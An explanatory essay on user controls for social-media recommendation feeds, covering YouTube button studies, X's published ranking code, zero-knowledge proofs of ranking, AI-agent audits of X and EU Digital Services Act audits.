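Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026) points out that Meta's October announcement gave no public formula for the weight of requests. Postoria sells tools for managing social media accounts, and it published the article within a day of the launch to advise brands on how to adapt. The advice is mild, mainly that brands should make clear what a post is about. But the timing shows how fast marketers respond to such changes, and a company might reasonably fear that they would design posts around a published weight.

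That concern doesn't explain why users can't see the effect on their own feeds. Instagram already labels the posts it recommends because of a listed interest, so it could presumably count them and report, for example, that 12 of the last 50 posts came from "climate research". A marketer would learn very little from that total, but users could see when a request had stopped working. Pilot's users welcomed this kind of figure.

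### TikTok, YouTube and X

TikTok users can adjust how much of a subject appears with a tool called Manage Topics, and there are separate keyword filters. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) notes that TikTok says its topic controls do not eliminate a subject. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, thinks people should see such limits wherever they make the choice. If they don't, someone who turns politics down to the lowest setting could take every remaining political video as proof that the control is fake.

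YouTube's established controls apply to single videos and channels. Viewers can press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", dislike a video, or delete it from their watch history. The history shows viewers what they have watched, but not what YouTube has concluded from it. YouTube might have taken a deleted video about an election as a sign of interest in politics, in news, or in a particular presenter.

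X publishes more of its general procedure than the other platforms do, including code, so a competent reader can learn which stages a post passes through. But its description doesn't cover typed requests, and muting words is an imprecise substitute for them.

### MySky's panel

MySky, a Bluesky feed, differs from the large platforms mainly in how much it shows about each post. Its "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows the post's source, its ranking and the effect of diversification, which spreads out similar posts. MySky's makers, Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, describe the feed in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026).

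Users can easily mistake diversification for the system ignoring their requests. In the case of the climate scientist who posts ten times a day, an Instagram user would see only that the scientist's posts had become scarce. On MySky, the user could open one of the lower-ranked posts, see that diversification had moved it, and adjust that stage instead of adding another request for climate research.

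MySky explains its ranking but, as of September 2026, didn't yet accept typed descriptions. Meta's Facebook accepts them but doesn't show how the ranking uses them. Adding them to MySky will make its ranking harder to explain, because its panel will have to cover a language model's judgement of each post as well as a sum of known components.

MySky has more than 60,000 daily users, which shows that a detailed panel can work outside a laboratory. The number doesn't show whether the panel attracted those users or how many of them open it. They also looked for a different feed on a network that lets people choose one, which most people on Facebook have never done.

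### Why companies mix requests with behaviour

Trattner notes that Meta combines what people type with the signals it already uses. Meta explained why in 2022, when it introduced the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. It argued that direct feedback is scarce, whereas likes and other interactions generate billions of examples. The climate reader's request contains two facts about them. Their behaviour can reveal much of what the request leaves out, such as whether they prefer charts to videos as formats and ice to farming as topics.

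Meta also acknowledged that behaviour can mislead, because some people like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it. In January 2026 the company went further by asking randomly chosen Facebook viewers to rate how well a video matched their interests, on a five-point scale, and training a model on the answers (PPC Land, *meta shifts facebook reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). It did this because watch time and likes were failing to capture what people wanted to see. The surveys may improve recommendations for everyone, but a viewer who answers one can't see what their answer changed.

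Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave another reason in a June 2026 post reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide. Recommendations show people things they wouldn't have thought to look for and help creators without an audience find one. A feed containing only what users had requested would lose these benefits. Mosseri also conceded that a feed built on prediction reduces people's sense of agency. When he previewed more prominent buttons and gestures for Your Algorithm that month, The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) observed that users still wanted a chronological feed of the people they follow.

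These are good reasons to mix signals when someone asks for more of a subject, but they are much weaker when someone asks for none. To carry out "no party politics", the software has to identify which posts are party politics, which doesn't require a large record of the reader's clicks. The reader can still discover unexpected things in posts on other subjects.

Trattner similarly distinguishes between training a profile through behaviour and correcting it deliberately. A person who read obsessively about an illness while a friend awaited test results has trained the system to show more about it. If they then say they no longer want the subject, but the system treats this as one more signal, reading about it just once more could bring it back. Instagram also lets users reset their recommendations, but a reset erases everything the system has learned just to remove one mistake, and the system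 then starts learning from behaviour again.

Trattner would let "show less" remain flexible, so long as people know what it means, but would make an explicit pause or removal last for its stated period unless the user changes it. Reading one article about a paused subject wouldn't end the pause, and accounts the user chose to follow would stay. This keeps most of the benefit of mixing signals. Classification errors would remain, so the reader would still occasionally see a party broadcast misclassified as a documentary.

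Companies have a commercial interest in where they draw this line. Ammon News says customisable feeds help platforms boost engagement as well as benefiting users. Both benefit when the climate reader asks for more of something they will read, but granting a request to remove the political arguments that keep the reader on the app for 40 minutes would reduce engagement.

### Tests of YouTube's buttons

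The best-known test of whether such controls work is *Does This Button Work?*, which the Mozilla Foundation published in September 2022. It drew on 22,722 volunteers who had installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. When someone pressed the button, what the extension sent YouTube depended on their group, and for one group it sent nothing.

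Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones people had rejected. Research assistants compared pairs of videos by eye, and a model trained on their judgements extended the comparison to the full set of more than 500 million recommendations.

"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations compared with sending no feedback, and deleting the video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. If the climate reader would otherwise have received 100 videos similar to a party broadcast, pressing "Not interested" on the broadcast would still have left about 89.

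People who install a Mozilla extension aren't typical YouTube viewers, but random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fair. Without the group whose button did nothing, Mozilla might have credited the buttons with a decline that would have happened anyway.

Whether the figures show YouTube to be dishonest depends on what its buttons promise. YouTube replied that its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. "Don't recommend channel" can work as named even if YouTube still recommends similar videos from other channels. "Not interested" is vaguer, and a viewer could reasonably expect it to remove more than one in nine similar videos.

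*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024) got a different result with automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic until the topic filled more of its homepage. It then repeatedly used one method to try to remove the topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

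The results are compatible because the studies tested different uses of the button. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it now and then while watching whatever they liked, perhaps including more of what they had rejected. The automated accounts had short histories with a single interest, and they pressed the button repeatedly. Their results show what the button can do for an unusually disciplined user, while Mozilla's figure is closer to what ordinary use achieved. YouTube may also have changed its system between the studies.

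Kaplan and colleagues found that on TikTok, too, "Not interested" worked but was hard to find. Together, these studies suggest that the buttons do affect recommendations, though one press can have less effect than people expect.

### Testing a request made in words

These results don't apply to the newer controls, which interpret sentences and often affect a whole subject. In an informal trial described in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, the writer added "snowboarding" to Your Algorithm and was surprised by how quickly the feed seemed to adjust. But the first clip, though tagged "snowboarding", showed freestyle skiing.

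The label let the writer see that the request had reached the ranking and that the software had misclassified the video. Without it, they might have assumed that Instagram had ignored the request and was showing skiing for some other reason. A single clip can't show how often requests reach the ranking or how often videos are misclassified. At the global launch, a reporter for Social Media Today wrote that the feature would give people "at least the illusion" of influence. Many people share that suspicion, but the remark isn't evidence for it.

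Trattner wants researchers to follow such requests for longer. They would check whether an excluded topic returns while the exclusion should still apply, whether "show less" makes a topic rarer than in a comparable feed, and whether people understand what replaced the topic.

Testing Dear Algo requires a particularly careful comparison because the request is itself a public post. An account that writes "Dear Algo, show me more climate research" has posted about climate research, which might affect its recommendations even if the feature did nothing. The comparison account should therefore post the same words without "Dear Algo". Testers would also need some accounts that open climate posts and some that ignore them, to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the clicks that follow it. The invented figures below show the average number of climate posts among the first 50 posts.

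| What the account does | Days 1–3 | Days 4–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post, ignores climate posts | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary post, opens climate posts | 5 | 9 |
| Dear Algo request, ignores climate posts | 15 | 3 |
| Dear Algo request, opens climate posts | 18 | 16 |

In this example, for accounts that ignore climate posts, the request adds 12 of them while it is active and has no effect after it expires. For accounts that open the posts, the effect lasts: they see 16 climate posts after the request expires, while the comparison accounts see 9. The request gave them more climate posts to click on, and the main algorithm learned from the clicks, as Hayes said it should.

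To test a request for "less party politics", testers would first have to build up each account's interest in politics, as the researchers did with their YouTube accounts, because a new account may see too little of it to reduce. After making the request on all the accounts, they should open an occasional political post on some of them. If politics returns faster on those accounts while the request is still active, the software is treating the request as one more signal alongside clicks, and a reader who wants politics gone must also avoid clicking on it.

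## How could anyone check that the published process is the one that runs?

Matched accounts can show whether a Dear Algo request changes a feed, but neither they nor anything the platform displays can show which program produced the feed. Suppose a company publishes code that gives the climate reader's request a weight of 0.6 but runs a version with a weight of 0.4. The reader would still see political posts at the top of the feed. The published code, the model's name and the panel beside each post could look the same as if the company ran the published version, because the company writes all three.

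### What X has published

X is the only major social network to publish parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The table lists what X's main releases added.

| Release | What outsiders gained | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code | The trained models and the data behind them |
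| January 2026 | Code for a new ranker, based on the design of the language model Grok | A complete pipeline to run, and the signal weights |
| May 2026 | A complete pipeline with a small model | The production model and the signal weights |
| August 2026 | The signal weights and more of the filtering code | Users' private data, and proof that X runs this code |

When Twitter (now X) first released its recommendation code, its owner Elon Musk said the "acid test" was whether outsiders could work out fairly accurately what users would probably see, according to ForkLog's *Twitter published the source code of its recommendation algorithm*. The code alone couldn't pass that test, because Twitter released neither the models that rank posts nor their training data, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's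 Open Source Algorithm*, called the code highly redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

Musk promised in January 2026 to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). After the May release, X's repository showed three recorded changes, fewer than that schedule implies.

"Weights" has two meanings here. Signal weights set how much each predicted action, such as a like, counts towards a post's score. Model weights are numbers learned from users' behaviour that produce those predictions. An unsigned analysis, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), describes the model in the May release as a two-layer toy and notes that X withheld the production weights. A programmer could follow a post through every stage, but the scores wouldn't match those in the app.

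The August release supplied the signal weights, allowing comparisons that nobody could have worked out from the May code. The Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) puts copying a link, in its title, at 40 times the value of a like. Suppose X's model gives the climate reader a 10% chance of liking a joke and a 0.5% chance of copying the link to a paper on sea ice. If a like counts as 1, the joke gains 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from likes, and the paper gains 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 from copied links.

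According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X also began to let people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing any labels it has applied to their account or posts. A climate scientist whose posts had stopped reaching people could find a label there, if the file is complete.

Published code shows programmers what a program would do when run. It also makes lying riskier, because a former employee or an outside test could reveal that X runs different code. But it doesn't show that X used this program, with these settings, to build the climate reader's feed this morning.

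In July 2026, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code is what runs in the X app, according to Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026). As of 25 July, X had not named any reviewers or described a procedure, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026).

Reviewers with access to X's servers could build the program from the published code and check whether its digital fingerprint matches that of the program X runs. They would also have to check the settings and the trained model, because changing either can alter the feed even if the code stays the same. Their finding would apply only to the day and the servers they examined, and everyone else would have to trust their report.

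### A proof that keeps the model secret

With a zero-knowledge proof, users wouldn't have to take a reviewer's word. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. For example, you could prove you had solved a sudoku without showing the numbers you filled in.

Shortly after the first release, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter’s Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*, proposed that Twitter use these proofs for its ranking model. Twitter had a reason to keep the model's weights private, because it had learned them from users' data. The proposal works like this:

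1. Twitter computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. Any change to the weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint.
2. The model scores a post for one reader. Twitter gives the reader the score and the inputs, which are facts about the post and about the reader's activity.
3. Twitter's software writes out the calculation as a long series of simple arithmetic steps. From these it generates a proof that Twitter knows weights which match the fingerprint and turn these inputs into this score.
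4. The reader's software checks the proof against the fingerprint, the inputs and the score. It never receives the weights.

Suppose the model has only two weights, 0.7 and 0.2, and a post's inputs are 0.9 and 0.3. The score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. Weights of 0.5 and 0.8 would also give 0.69, so the reader can't tell from the score which weights produced it. But the second pair has a different fingerprint, so Twitter couldn't use it to produce a valid proof.

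Checking the proof took 8.4 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, once the data had loaded. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that checking a proof usually takes far less computation than producing one, so a phone could check a calculation too large for it to run.

A valid proof would convince anyone who checks it that the committed model produced the score from those inputs. It wouldn't show that the inputs were true. If Twitter recorded that the climate reader had watched 40 political videos when they had watched four, the proof would still be valid, though the reader could see the wrong number and object. Twitter would also have to publish the same fingerprint for everybody, because otherwise it could commit to a different model for each reader. It would have to publish a new fingerprint every time it retrained the model.

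The proposal covers only the ranking model. The software that gathers and filters posts would need its own proofs, and Kang and colleagues suggest that other cryptographic tools could provide them. In the meantime, they propose spot checks. If the climate reader knows that a glaciologist has published a paper but can't find it in the feed, they could ask for proofs of its score and of the scores of the posts they did see. If the paper scored 0.8 and the posts on screen scored about 0.6, something other than the ranking model kept it out. The cause could be censorship, or just a rule against showing too many posts by one author. This check works only if the reader already knows that the paper exists, so it would miss most of what a filter removes.

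A proof also doesn't show that the model is a good one. If the company has committed to giving the reader's request a weight of 0.4, the proof will confirm that it used that weight, and the political posts will stay on top. Someone has to examine the committed model itself. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica et al., 2024) shows how outsiders could do this while the company keeps its weights and training data secret, although the company has to disclose the model's architecture. For instance, an auditor might test whether the model consistently scores one party's posts lower than another's.

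### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes much longer than checking one. Kang's software needed about four seconds on a laptop to prove that a small model had read a handwritten digit. It needed up to 45 minutes for a model that recognizes objects in photographs with 92.4% accuracy. In September 2023, Kang gave the time for Twitter's recommendation model as six hours. If every post needed its own six-hour proof, one machine would take twelve and a half days to produce the proofs for a feed of 50 posts.

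The technology has improved since then. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a compiler that can handle Twitter's model and produces proofs up to five times faster, and up to 22 times smaller, than earlier systems designed for image models. Because the speedup is relative to those systems, dividing the six hours by five would not give the new proving time.

Proofs remain impractical for the largest AI models. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that they would add delays and computing costs orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, and none of the four vendors it examined offers them. This is a problem for feeds that follow typed requests, because many of them use a large language model to evaluate posts. Proofs might be easier for a design like CTRL-Rec's, which needs only a small model for each new request.

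Sites with small recommenders may already be able to prove which algorithm they run. Giza, which develops this kind of software, says its own product lets the news site Rekt News prove that each recommendation came from a published algorithm, and lets readers' browsers check the proof immediately. But this is much easier for a modest recommender on one site than for a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

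### Letting someone else run the feed

Open protocols let a user who distrusts a platform's ranking hand the job to someone else. On Bluesky, the operator of a custom feed does the ranking on their own server. When a user opens the feed, the operator's server returns a list of posts, and Bluesky fetches and displays them. The climate reader no longer has to trust Bluesky to rank posts honestly, but still has to trust several parties:

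| Who | What the reader trusts them to do |
|---|---|
| The feed's operator | Run the published code and apply the reader's rules |
| The supplier of the language model, if the feed uses one | Run the model that the operator names |
| Bluesky | Supply the operator with all the public posts, and show the operator's list unchanged |

Bonsai's users, for example, relied on a university team, OpenAI and Bluesky. They may have had good reasons to trust the team more than a company that sells advertising, but they couldn't check what ran on the team's server either.

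Programmers can check more on Bluesky than on X because Bluesky's posts are public. If an operator publishes a feed's code, a programmer can run it on the same posts at the same moment and compare the two lists. This works well for a feed built on keywords or a list of approved accounts, but less well if the ranking depends on a private record of the reader's clicks, or on a language model that may score the same post differently the next time. Someone with the skills can also run their own copy of the feed, so they no longer need to trust an operator. X's users don't get this option when X publishes its code because, as one Slashdot reader pointed out, nobody can use a modified version without access to X's users and their posts.

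Bluesky users can also switch feeds easily, which gives operators a reason to behave well. But people switch only when they notice a problem, and an operator who slips a friend's posts into a climate feed twice a week could probably do so for years without anyone noticing.

### AI agents that pose as users

Outsiders can also test a feed without permission by running accounts and recording what they see. Earlier audits usually relied on simple scripts, which don't behave much like people, or on volunteers, whose age and habits researchers can't change. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used language models to run the accounts.

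The researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas, which the researchers built from census data and a survey of Americans' political views. For each post, a language model selected whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, as the account's persona would. Every account browsed both the "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts first. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views in total.

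X's algorithm showed the agents more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. It did not significantly increase left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning personas.

The researchers also tested whether X treats people differently because of who they appear to be. Each persona had 80 accounts, some with a different age, gender or location on the profile. Since all 80 followed the same instructions, the researchers could measure the effect of the profile alone:

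effect = average outcome with profile A − average outcome with profile B, for the same persona

Averaged over all personas, age, gender and location made little difference, but the number of statistically significant effects on individual personas was about twice what chance would produce. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. For example, one persona might see 36% political posts when its profile gives an age of 55 and 30% when it gives 25, an effect of 6 points. If another persona shows an effect of −6 points, the average is zero, even though X's algorithm responds to age in both cases.

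An audit like this shows how a feed behaves, but rarely which code is running. The extra right-leaning posts don't contradict anything X has published, because a model that predicts engagement could favour them without any rule about politics. To catch a company running different code, testers need a precise prediction from the published code. For example, if 100 agents mute "Labour" and keep seeing the word, either the published filter for muted words has a fault or it isn't the one running.

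Agents like these would also be good for testing typed requests, because they would keep reacting to posts in character. Their behavior would be closer to ordinary use than that of the scripted accounts used to test YouTube's buttons.

The findings about X are two years old, and X has since published code for a new ranker. It is also uncertain how closely the agents resemble real users. Morosini and colleagues argue that comparing accounts with the same persona cancels out any oddities in the agents' behaviour. That is reasonable for the tests of age, gender and location, but it doesn't show that the agents' feeds were typical of what Americans saw that November.

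### What European law requires

Auditors who work under the EU's Digital Services Act can go inside a company, which outside researchers can't. Three articles of the law matter most here:

- Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters their recommenders use. If users can change these, the controls must be easy to reach.
- Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.
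- Article 37 requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The reports go to the European Commission, and the public can read a version without the confidential parts.

Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish their code or weights, so the audit is the main way to find out whether the platforms' general descriptions are true.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first audit reports, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The auditors had to decide whether users could really adjust their recommendations, but they used different methods.

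| Platform | What the auditors say they did | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | How large the change was, and whether it lasted |
| Facebook and Instagram | Confirmed that users could find and change the options | Whether changing them altered the feed |
| TikTok | Tried to establish whether the options worked throughout the period, but couldn't get enough evidence | Whether they did |

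TikTok received a negative conclusion and the others positive ones. Solarova and colleagues point out that only the auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached a negative conclusion. A reader comparing the results could easily decide that TikTok's controls were the worst, when KPMG may just have applied a stricter standard. Under the standard EY applied to Facebook and Instagram, a "no party politics" setting could pass if users could find it, even if it removed no posts.

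The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing, where a procedure that works today will normally work tomorrow. Recommenders are less stable, so a check on one day is weak evidence of how they will work over the next month. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be less demanding.

The study covers only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe more thorough tests. These were the first audits of their kind, so later ones may be better. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with automated accounts that run for weeks. Such tests could show, for example, whether choosing the option without profiling changes anything. They research these tests themselves, but acknowledge that the accounts behave unnaturally and that the results are hard to reproduce.

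The Commission's latest cases concern harm to users. On 6 November 2026 it accused TikTok of failing to stop its recommender from drawing people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). Four weeks later the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam adverts (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Both findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

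The TikTok case shows what regulators can do that other outsiders can't, although neither case is about whether a platform has described its ranking truthfully. The Commission's investigators compared the risks TikTok had identified in its own assessments with what it then did about them. With similar access, they could compare a platform's published description of its ranking with the settings on its servers.

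### Do expert checks reassure anyone else?

Few people will read X's code, check a proof or open an audit report. How much everyone else benefits depends partly on whether they believe the experts who do, and the evidence on that is anecdotal.

When Slashdot covered X's August release, one commenter asked how anybody could be sure that X was running the published code. Another expected most of the code to be genuine, but thought it would leave out the "levers" that staff could pull on the live system. Others thought the insight was worth having anyway. Slashdot's readers are unusually technical, and many of the commenters had strong opinions about Musk, so the thread shows only that publishing code doesn't satisfy everyone who could read it. The Bonsai user who asked for open code seemed more willing to be reassured by it, but that was only one person.

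Software could do the checking. A browser might verify the proof for each post and display a green tick, so the climate reader would benefit from the cryptography without understanding it. But a company could also display a green tick when there is no proof, and people might, at least for a while, trust it as readily as the nutrition app's users trusted empty explanations.

A genuine tick would show that the committed model had produced the score, but the climate reader might think it meant that the feed had followed their request. A more informative notice would include the checker, the date and the limits of the check: "On 1 December, outside reviewers confirmed that this feed uses the published ranking model. They did not check the filters." A reader who was missing a paper on sea ice would then know that the filters might have removed it.

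Researchers could test such notices by giving people a feed with a faulty filter and a ranking model that matches the published one. One group would see the tick, another the full notice and a third neither. If the tick makes people less likely to look for the fault, it has raised their trust in a part of the system that nobody checked.
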